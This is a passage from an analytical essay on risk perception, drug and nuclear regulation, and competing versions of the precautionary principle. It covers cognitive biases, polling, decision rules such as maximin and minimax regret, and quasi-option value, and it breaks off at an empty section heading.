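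Strong emotion can make people almost ignore how likely a harm is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risky experiment. When the risk was losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Sunstein calls this *probability neglect* and thinks it explains why assurances that a meltdown is very unlikely do so little to calm people. However, each person saw only one probability, so nobody knowingly treated the two alike. People also had an obvious dollar figure to work from when pricing the $20 loss, but not when pricing the shock.

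*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could kill some children through side effects. The subjects gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5. When the deaths came from the vaccine sometimes failing to prevent the flu, rather than from side effects, the average rose to 7.1, even though the child's risk at any given death rate was the same.

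Uncertainty made people hesitate when it concerned the effects of acting, but not the effects of doing nothing. In another version, Ritov and Baron said that only 100 children in 10,000 were susceptible to the side effects and that no available test could identify them. The average answer fell to about 4.4, although parents learned nothing useful about their own child. When Ritov and Baron said the same about susceptibility to the flu, the average did not change.

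This version of the experiment had only about 20 subjects. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most people in these studies showed no bias, though a substantial minority did, but in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) they wrote that most had answered well below 9. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) tested 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks were balanced. Connolly and Reb argued that the earlier way of asking had been misleading, and that people mainly choose whichever option they expect to regret less.

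The evidence is stronger for blame. In an experiment from a 1991 paper, a tennis player hopes his opponent will eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Baron and Ritov report that 10 of 33 people thought it worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to stay silent while the opponent chose it, and none thought the reverse. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists a successful 2020 replication of an experiment from the same paper, with 313 people. In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

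Some of these biases fit the history of nuclear power better than others. A utility that builds a coal plant is acting just as much as one that builds a reactor, so omission bias would not lead it to choose coal. Loss aversion should have protected reactors that were already running, but Germany closed its reactors. Sunstein's account can also explain opposite facts. When discussing availability, he says people fear nuclear power because it is familiar, but when discussing loss aversion, he lists it among the risks people fear because they seem new. Dread and memorable accidents are better explanations because they apply to both planned and existing reactors.

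People can also notice a precaution's downsides once someone points them out. Sunstein repeats Howard Margolis's example of New York parents who demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although the risk to a child was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. When they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, they changed their minds. In polls from the late 1990s, 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, but 52% said they would not support it if it cost the average household $50 a month. These people had overlooked downsides that they cared about, as the fourth premise predicts. But those downsides affected them personally and soon, unlike the lost benefits of a reactor that nobody built.

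### Blame and the approval of drugs

Officials have another reason to be cautious, because the public may punish them for approving something harmful but never notice the harm from delaying something useful. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and cause 500. If a regulator approves it, the families of the 500 can blame the drug. If the regulator delays it for a year, the net loss is 4,500 lives, but the death certificates of the 5,000 people it would have saved list heart disease, and their families have no reason to suspect the regulator.

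President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market. In 1974 the agency's head, Alexander Schmidt, complained that hearings criticising drug approvals were too frequent to count, but that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Many medicines then reached British patients years before they reached Americans, which critics called the "drug lag". Dale Gieringer estimated in the *Cato Journal* in 1985 that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while the agency's stricter standards prevented only about 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. Critics often cited beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell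 had estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

Practolol also gives reason to distrust such estimates, because a calculation based on a drug's expected benefits can miss harms that nobody has yet discovered. After the drug had been used in Britain for several years, doctors found that it could damage the eyes and cause severe scarring inside the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Safer beta blockers existed, so the delay probably did lead to deaths. Gieringer's figure for the harm prevented is also limited, because he compared the United States with foreign countries that had their own drug regulators. It measures only the benefit of being stricter than those regulators.

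Regulators' incentives can change when people know that delay is harming them. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency start charging companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the FDA later approved drugs faster than its European counterpart. People who would have breathed cleaner air if a reactor had been built cannot organise in this way, because they don't know who they are.

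The NRC has had even less reason than the FDA to consider forgone benefits, because it has no responsibility for deaths from coal. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. But nuclear regulators have also had reasons to be lenient. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated them. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and prepared to order it to close by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the agency.

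### What death counts leave out

Slovic argued that ordinary people often know less about a hazard than experts do but have a richer idea of what makes it bad, and he never thought public fear of reactors was simply a mistake. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette developed this defence in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). In her view, experts who define risk as expected deaths are making an ethical choice and presenting it as a measurement. People can reasonably object more to a risk they did not consent to, or one that mostly benefits somebody else. When the facts are uncertain, she would rather protect the public from harm than protect companies from needless restrictions, because the public did not choose the risk and has less power to avoid it.

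Consent and fairness are equally good reasons to regulate reactors and coal plants. People who live downwind of a coal plant didn't agree to breathe its smoke, and much of its electricity goes elsewhere.

Catastrophe and trust are better reasons to treat the two differently. A thousand deaths scattered across a continent leave every town functioning, whereas an accident can destroy a community even if it kills few people. Deaths per TWh leave out most of what the people evacuated around Fukushima lost. People also had good reason to distrust the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, which had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. Slovic pointed out that even a harmless accident can be informative. Three Mile Island showed that the people in charge had misunderstood the reactor, which was a good reason to worry about similar ones.

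The legal scholar Dan Kahan, working with Slovic and others, criticised Sunstein for treating disagreements about values as errors of reasoning. In Kahan's surveys, people who favoured equality and collective responsibility tended to fear nuclear power, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom tended not to. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, the gap between these groups was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. If ignorance were the main cause of the dispute, the gap should have been narrower. People who knew more were less concerned about nuclear power overall, so ignorance may still contribute. The finding also doesn't show which group judges the risk correctly.

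### Normal accidents and unseen precautions

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different defence of public fear in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, and *tightly coupled* if one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Reactors are both. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. When engineers add backup equipment, they create new interactions and new ways to fail. Perrow concluded that serious accidents, however rare, are a normal property of such systems, and that societies should give up nuclear power.

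His theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. One meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years and one per 100,000 would both fit it, so the theory cannot overturn a comparison of death rates. Other researchers have studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. But Diablo Canyon needs more than seven times as many employees and consultants as a fossil-fuel plant of similar output, according to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*.

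In that essay, Taylor Dotson argues that the nuclear dispute is political and that more facts will not end it. He borrows the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science" for questions that people can state in scientific terms but science cannot answer. He notes that estimates of Chernobyl's death toll differ by a factor of about 5,000, and that each depends on a choice about whose deaths to count. This is a good argument against claiming that science alone can decide whether to build reactors, but it does not make every estimate equally good. Yablokov's estimate, the highest, depends on attributing every clean-up worker's death to the accident, which is a factual error whatever one's values.

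Dotson's stronger argument is that nuclear power has done limited harm so far mostly because of constant spending on safety, and much less because of the reactors themselves. If he is right, the low death rate cannot show that the spending was excessive.

The benefits of successful precaution are hard to see for the same reason as the benefits lost to restriction. Nobody can name the people who would have died if the reactor lid at Davis-Besse had burst. The value of Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is clear only because other countries allowed the drug. West Germany had thousands of births affected by it, while the United States, with more than three times the population, had fewer than 50.

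The same biases can also favour a dangerous technology. Asbestos and leaded petrol had immediate benefits, but their harm was slow, scattered and hard to trace, so governments took decades to act. Coal smoke is another example. People are therefore likely to overlook a forgone benefit when it is diffuse and the feared harm is vivid, as with nuclear power. But the fourth premise is too broad if it means that people generally neglect benefits more than harms.

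### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Recent American polls suggest that fear of nuclear power has eased but is still common. The figures below come from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) and a survey by the climate non-profit ecoAmerica, *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026).

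| View | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 55% (2023) | 61% (2025) |
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center) | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| Favour a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup) | 40% (2007) | 45% (2026) |
| Concerned about health and safety (ecoAmerica) | 80% (2018) | 73% (2026) |
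| Concerned about waste (ecoAmerica) | 84% (2018) | 72% (2026) |
| Concerned about cost (ecoAmerica) | 65% (2018) | 70% (2026) |

Higher energy prices may have affected the answers from March 2026, when a military conflict with Iran was disrupting energy markets (Pew Research Center, 2026). But support had already risen by 2025. A rise of 16 percentage points in five years suggests that dread of reactors is less fixed than the psychological studies might imply. Safety is still the most common reason for opposition, and 44% of opponents gave it in the 2025 Pew survey.

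Party explains less of the disagreement than Dotson's account might suggest. In the same survey, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured more nuclear plants, a smaller gap than for any other energy source. The gap between men and women was much larger, with 74% of men and 44% of women in favour.

In the US, 53% of people would still oppose a nuclear plant in their area. This is partly a general dislike of large industrial buildings nearby. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten oppose a local AI data centre, even though it poses no risk of a meltdown.

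Opinion may be softening elsewhere too. In Australia, which has never had a nuclear power plant, almost two-thirds of people think the country should consider nuclear energy, according to World Nuclear News' *Cross-party interest in Australian nuclear future, poll suggests* (2026). However, a pro-nuclear group commissioned the poll, and people who are willing to consider reactors may not agree to build them.

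## What the precautionary principle asks for

According to Sunstein, the precautionary principle had entered at least 14 international documents by 2003. Andreessen wanted to discard it, and More wanted to replace it. Critics blame the principle for false alarms, while its defenders point to missed warnings, such as those about asbestos. The two sides are often arguing about different rules, because versions of the principle differ so much that a government could obey one and break another.

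### Three kinds of precaution

The mildest well-known version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under this version, a government facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use scientific uncertainty as its reason for putting off cost-effective measures. The rule excludes only this reason for delay, so a government that does nothing because action would be unpopular still complies, as Turner and Hartzell point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004).

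Sunstein accepts versions like this one. He calls them truisms but thinks they are useful, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. Sunstein also largely approves of the European Commission's guidance from 2000, under which officials should keep precautions proportionate and examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

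About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their version covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small or temporary. It calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The full text also requires an open and democratic process and a review of all the alternatives, including taking no action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces it.

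The strictness of the Wingspread version depends on what the proponent has to prove. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, observes that if a company need only show that the benefits probably exceed the harms, the rule amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the company must show that there is no risk of serious harm, the rule bans almost everything. Putting some of the burden on companies is useful in practice because it gives them a reason to study whether their products are safe, while a company that may sell a product until somebody proves harm has a reason to avoid studying it.

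The strictest versions prohibit an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. A 1994 conference on the protection of European seas declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient to stop it. The legal scholar Richard Stewart described two milder remedies. Regulators can require a margin of safety or require companies to use the best available technology.

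The philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. A *damage condition* specifies the kind of harm, a *knowledge condition* specifies how much evidence of that harm is needed, and a *remedy* specifies what to do when a case meets both conditions.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Some evidence, short of full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
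| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat whose causes are not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| European seas conference, 1994 | A sufficiently serious worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Any adverse effect | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed |

Manson's scheme makes it easier to see what a version of the principle leaves unspecified. Turner and Hartzell argue that the Wingspread statement is vague in all three parts. It does not specify whether a gardener's use of weedkiller counts as a harm, how much evidence is needed to establish a threat, or who pays for the precautions. They tried several more precise wordings and concluded that the more precise they made the principle, the less plausible it became.

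Manson's example of a precise version is the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. But a god might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, any remedy might itself cause a catastrophe.

### Sunstein's objection

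Sunstein developed this problem into the best-known objection to the principle. He directed it at a strong version, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

1. The strong version forbids any step that carries a possible risk of harm.
2. Allowing a technology, restricting it and doing nothing are all steps.
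3. In the cases that matter, each of these steps carries such a risk.
4. The strong version therefore forbids every option.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Sunstein supports with two kinds of example. Regulation can deprive people of a benefit, as in the drug lag. It can also replace one risk with another. In 2001, the head of the EPA worried that strict limits on arsenic would force small water companies to close, and that their customers would dig private wells containing even more arsenic. Similarly, Sunstein argues that a country that bans nuclear reactors will probably burn more coal. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others, for the psychological reasons already described.

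Sunstein's argument succeeds against outright prohibition. Defenders reply that most versions of the principle are narrower than the one he attacks, because only serious threats trigger them, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Both points are fair, but a regulator can find out which danger is greater only by comparing them, and the strictest versions don't allow that. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't solve the problem either, because the evidence that a remedy is harmful may also meet that minimum.

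Another reply is that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to provide benefits, so a death from a new technology should count for more than a death the technology would have prevented. Clarke answers with the case of a well-meaning bystander who is about to set off a bomb by accident. Knocking him out with a rock would harm him, but it would be right if it saved many people. Steel adds in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that imposing a regulation is itself an action. If a ban on reactors leads to deaths from coal smoke, the government has helped cause them.

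### Maximin and catastrophes

Some philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by starting from *maximin*, the rule that people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Maximin compares the worst case of every option, including doing nothing, so it does not forbid them all. People can also use it when nobody knows the probabilities.

Maximin's weakness is that it judges each option only by its worst case. Suppose one health programme will save either 7,000 or 6,000 lives, depending on circumstances officials cannot control, and another will save either 15,000 or 5,000. The numbers come from an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, read here as thousands of lives. Maximin selects the first programme, because 6,000 is more than 5,000, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would save 15,000. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that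 a New Yorker following maximin would keep a dull, badly paid job and turn down an excellent one in Chicago, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

A related rule, *minimax regret*, avoids this result in the health example. An option's regret is how far its outcome falls short of the best available in the same circumstances. The first programme could fall short by 8,000 lives and the second by 1,000, so the rule selects the second. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke recommended minimax regret in 1993 as a basis for precaution because it gives weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson preferred maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case. Steel notes that the precautionary principle cannot be both rules, since they often lead to opposite choices.

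The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agreed that maximin is a bad general rule. In 2006 he proposed using it only when decision makers know little or nothing about the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face alternatives with possible outcomes that they could hardly accept. He took these conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added that the unacceptable outcomes must be realistic. Other writers also require this, and one of them calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement", according to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster.

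Gardiner thought climate change might meet these conditions. Gardiner (2004) had quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's estimate that a climate programme costing 2% of American output forever would delay a doubling of income per person by only two years, from 2060 to 2062. Someone who regards that delay as trivial has little to gain from forgoing the programme and taking the risk.

Few other disputes fit Gardiner's conditions so well. Clarke gives the example of engineered crops, whose supporters say they could help to feed the world. Opponents reply that the crops will not achieve this or that other methods could, not that feeding the world matters little. Steel objects that the decision is easy when Gardiner's conditions hold, because almost any sensible rule recommends a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe. Gardiner's version therefore avoids Sunstein's objection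 but is little help when the precaution is expensive or dangerous.

One reason to focus on worst cases is that the probabilities are unknown. Another, described in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, is that people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is 20 cents smaller. People make the same kind of choice when they buy insurance.

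Sunstein later accepted a limited version of the principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases in which the harm could be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. Regulators may then plan for the worst case, but they must consider what the precautions cost and whether they could cause another catastrophe. A year later he added a version for irreversible harms, based on the value of keeping choices open. Both proposals are consistent with his original objection, which was to ignoring the risks that precautions create.

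### Steel's test of consistency

Steel tries to keep the principle useful outside Gardiner's easy cases. He treats the three parts as adjustable and adds a rule for adjusting them, called *proportionality*, which has two requirements. *Consistency* means that the standard of harm and evidence that justifies a remedy must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that officials should choose the least costly remedy that passes this test.

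Suppose officials restrict arsenic in drinking water whenever there is some evidence that it will kill people. If there is equally good evidence that a strict limit would kill people by driving them to contaminated wells, the limit fails the consistency test. Paying for filters at small water companies might pass it. Steel also requires that officials not use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious threat, so they should use the least demanding standard of evidence that still leads to consistent recommendations.

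Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, argued in 2006 that precaution conflicts with basic rules of rational choice, however carefully its supporters word it. One of his proofs concerns a rule under which the option less likely to cause a catastrophe is better, and options equally likely to cause one are equally good. Suppose two dams each have a 1% chance of collapsing. If the first dam stands, farmers are more likely to have a good harvest than a poor one, while with the second the chances are reversed. Under the rule, the dams are equally good, but the first is plainly better. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), the philosopher Rush Stewart proved that the conflict remains even if decision makers cannot compare every pair of outcomes or probabilities.

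Supporters of precaution can escape this proof by letting ordinary benefits break ties, as Stewart acknowledges they might. Peterson's other proof is harder to avoid. It assumes that some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would exactly offset a worse mix of ordinary outcomes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) rejects this assumption because many supporters of precaution believe that nobody can weigh catastrophes and ordinary outcomes on the same scale. That defence is weak for power plants, since accidents and everyday pollution both kill people.

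### Reactors or coal in 1975

To see how far the versions of the precautionary principle differ, suppose that in 1975, when reactor orders were collapsing, a government had to choose between ten 1-gigawatt reactors and ten 1-gigawatt coal plants. Either set would generate about 2,400 TWh over 30 years.

Officials knew something about the dangers of both. Rasmussen's new study estimated that the worst accident it considered would kill about 3,300 people quickly and another 1,500 a year through cancer for perhaps 30 years, or roughly 48,000 in all. Physicists already disputed the cancer figures, and the Browns Ferry fire had just exposed a weakness in backup systems. But as far as anyone knew, no accident at a power reactor had killed a member of the public.

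The coal smog of December 1952, much of it from household fires, had killed about 4,000 Londoners. In 1970 the economists Lester Lave and Eugene Seskin reported in *Science* that American cities with dirtier air had higher death rates, though critics doubted that ordinary pollution was the cause. Scientists had also measured a steady rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958. In 1975 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling the concentration would warm the Earth by about 3°C. Nobody had yet detected this warming, and some climatologists thought dust and sulphur might cool the planet instead.

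The Rio version would not have settled whether to build coal plants or reactors. Officials could not have refused to fit coal plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, merely because Lave and Seskin's findings were uncertain. They also could not have refused to separate a reactor's safety cables merely because the chance of another fire was unknown. If reactors cost no more than coal plants, building them would have been a cost-effective measure against smoke and carbon dioxide. Someone worried about meltdowns could have made the same argument for building coal plants.

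Under the Wingspread version of the principle, the builders of both nuclear and coal plants would have had to justify their plans. If they had to show only that the benefits exceeded the harms, officials would have compared deaths per TWh. Neither kind of plant would have passed if builders had to rule out serious harm. The requirement to consider taking no action would have mattered in the United States, where utilities already had more capacity than they needed. They could have postponed both kinds of plant for several years, though their old coal plants would have kept polluting.

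Banning every technology until someone proves it safe would have ruled out both, along with the old coal plants that supplied electricity. Officials could have spared the coal plants by applying the rule only to new technologies, but that would have favored coal because it was familiar, no matter how many people it killed.

Under maximin, the choice depends on which worst cases officials include. An accident that killed 48,000 people would equal about 20 deaths for each TWh that the ten reactors generated. Officials who were sure that smoke killed fewer people than this would have chosen coal, and those who thought it might kill more would have chosen reactors. But a core melt was improbable. Rasmussen estimated one in 20,000 years of operation, which implies a 1.5% chance of a melt at ten reactors over 30 years. Even if every melt had killed 48,000 people, the expected loss would have been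 about 720 lives, or 0.3 per TWh. If the estimated chance was ten times too low, the expected loss would have been about 3 per TWh. Officials who followed maximin could therefore have chosen coal plants that were likely to kill several times as many people as the reactors.

Adding other dangers could reverse the answer again. The coal plants would have released about 2.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, too little to cause a climate catastrophe by themselves. If officials had regarded their choice as part of a policy that many countries would follow, coal's worst case would have been a severely altered climate, and maximin would have favoured reactors. After India's 1974 nuclear test, officials who considered the spread of weapons would have had to add nuclear war to the worst case for reactors.

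Gardiner's version gives no recommendation here. Neither choice guaranteed an acceptable minimum, and most governments cared a great deal about having more electricity.

Steel's version gives more definite advice. Suppose officials had acted on any scientifically plausible way a power plant could kill many people. This standard could not have justified banning reactors, because it also counted against the coal plants that would have replaced them. For the same reason, it could not have justified banning coal. It could have justified requiring scrubbers and separated cables, as long as they didn't make one kind of plant so expensive that utilities switched to the other.

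A stricter standard, requiring evidence of deaths that had already occurred, would have justified precautions against smoke but not against meltdowns or warming. Officials could then have replaced coal plants with reactors, or fitted scrubbers if that was cheaper, without contradicting themselves. But it would be dangerous as a general policy, because it would not justify precautions against a new technology that could cause a catastrophe until the catastrophe had happened.

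Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle would have applied to meltdowns and global warming before either had killed anyone. Officials following it would have favored affordable protection against accidents but opposed a reactor ban that committed the country to coal, because burning coal risked catastrophic warming. To reach that conclusion in 1975, they would have had to take warming seriously when the evidence for it was mainly rising carbon dioxide and a few calculations.

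## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

A government that does not know whether a technology is safe can often postpone the decision until it knows more. While it waits, society loses the benefits the technology would have brought, but waiting may prevent an irreversible mistake. Economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile. They count the forgone benefits in full, so even someone who thinks societies fear technology too much has reason to accept their argument.

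The argument for waiting before an irreversible choice dates from two papers published in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a government should let developers permanently transform a natural area. Their example was a virgin redwood forest that loggers want to clear, according to Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Planners who delay can still allow logging later, but they can't undo it. If people will learn more about the forest's value, planners should therefore reduce the expected benefit of logging "to reflect the loss of options it entails". Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions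 too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

### A worked example

Suppose deploying a new technology now immediately saves 10,000 lives. Researchers later find out whether it is harmless (90% probability) or harmful (10%). If it is harmless, it saves another 40,000 lives. If it is harmful, it kills 20,000 people if the government can withdraw it and 200,000 if nobody can.

Deploying an irreversible technology now saves an expected 10 + (0.9 × 40) − (0.1 × 200) = 26 thousand lives. A government that waits loses the first 10 thousand but deploys the technology only if it turns out to be harmless, which saves an expected 0.9 × 40 = 36 thousand. Waiting is better, even though the technology is probably harmless and deploying it now would save lives on average. Changing a single assumption can reverse this result.

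| Situation | Deploy now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible; waiting reveals the truth | 10 + 36 − 20 = 26 | 36 | Wait |
| Reversible; waiting reveals the truth | 10 + 36 − 2 = 44 | 36 | Deploy |
| Irreversible; waiting teaches nothing | 26 | 36 − 20 = 16 | Deploy |
| Irreversible; waiting reveals the truth but does permanent damage of 15 | 26 | 36 − 15 = 21 | Deploy |

If the government can withdraw the technology, waiting gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of only 2. Wildavsky's trial and error works well in this situation, but it works badly when the first error is permanent or takes decades to appear. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) quotes the legal scholars Clayton Gillette and James Krier, who wrote that delayed and irreversible harms "practically deny us the fruits of trial-and-error".

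If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble later and has lost 10. If research has a probability q of detecting a harmful technology, waiting is worth 16 + 20q, which exceeds 26 only when q is above 50%.

Often people learn about a technology mainly by using it. The United States learned what thalidomide did because other countries sold it, and if every government had waited, all would have learned much less. A small trial can solve this problem. Deploying a tenth of the technology yields 1 at once and risks a loss of 20 instead of 200. If the trial reveals the truth, it is worth 1 + 36 − 2 = 35, almost as much as waiting for free information. But the trial must stay small, which may be impossible with a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population.

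Delay can also do permanent damage, for instance if people burn more coal while they wait. In the example, damage of 15 is enough to make deployment the better choice, even though the technology is still irreversible and waiting reveals the truth.

The option of waiting also lowers the probability of harm that justifies restricting a technology. If the government had to choose now or never, it should deploy this one unless the probability of harm exceeded about 21%. If it can wait and learn the truth, it should deploy at once only if that probability is below 5%. Waiting gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 200 times the probability of harm, which is less than 10 only below 5%. A temporary restriction therefore needs much weaker evidence of harm than a permanent ban does.

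### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of learning before an irreversible choice *quasi-option value*. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the value of postponing when the decision maker will learn, minus the value of postponing when they will not. In the example, it is 36 − 16 = 20.

If X is the uncertain payoff from deploying later, and not deploying is worth 0, the formula is

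E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0),

where E means the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning X, and the second is the result of choosing on the basis of the average alone. Quasi-option value can never be negative, because someone who receives information can always ignore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

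Other economists use similar names for a different quantity. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, measured how much the option to wait adds to the best choice available without it. Here that is 36 − 26 = 10, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, prefers a definition that also gives 10. The definition matters in practice because an official who compared the 26 from deploying now with a quasi-option value of 20 would deploy by mistake. The official should compare the 26 with the full value of waiting, which is 36: the 20 plus the 16 that waiting is worth even without learning.

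Researchers have seldom measured quasi-option value, and their results vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests. In that study, uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up a lake in Iowa implicitly wanted compensation for deciding now instead of a year later, and the amount was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

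### When learning justifies less precaution

The worked example allows only two choices, but many decisions are about how much of something to use. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on the total amount people have used. It compares two societies that face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to discover how toxic the product is. The paper asks which society should use less of it now.

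Expecting to learn more later has two opposite effects on how much a society uses today. The society can adjust its later use to the facts, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to sacrifice now. But its future is also less predictable, since bad news would force it to cut back sharply. A cautious society prepares for that by using less now, just as a household with an unsteady income saves more.

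The balance depends on how the value of extra consumption changes as people become richer. Let v be the utility, or well-being, that people get from consumption. Economists measure *risk aversion* as A = −v″/v′ and *prudence*, the strength of the motive to save against an uncertain future, as P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of learning more reduces current use only if P > 2A. This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or the damage has only two possible levels. Otherwise, it is sufficient only for certain families of utility function.

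Economists often assume that v′, the value of an extra dollar, is proportional to x^−γ for a person with consumption x. Then A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, so P exceeds 2A only when γ is less than 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth more than half as much to someone twice as rich. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and many models of climate and the economy set it at 1, where the two effects cancel.

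In examples calculated by Gollier and colleagues with γ at 0.5, the best level of current use fell from 10 to 4 as expected learning increased. When they also assumed that nobody could remove the toxic substance faster than it decayed, the best level fell below 2. With γ at 2, expected learning raised the best level without this assumption. With the assumption, additional learning sometimes lowered it and sometimes raised it.

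Even when γ is above 1, both societies may have good reason to use very little of a dangerous product, but expected scientific progress is often not a further reason to use less. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found in 1997 that even in a textbook model of global warming, irreversibility could sometimes justify higher emissions today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the older view that irreversibility favours caution, arguing that it holds in more cases than economists had recognised, but accepts that it fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result is most likely to hold for the kind of choice they had in mind, such as whether to cut down a forest.

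### What counts as irreversible

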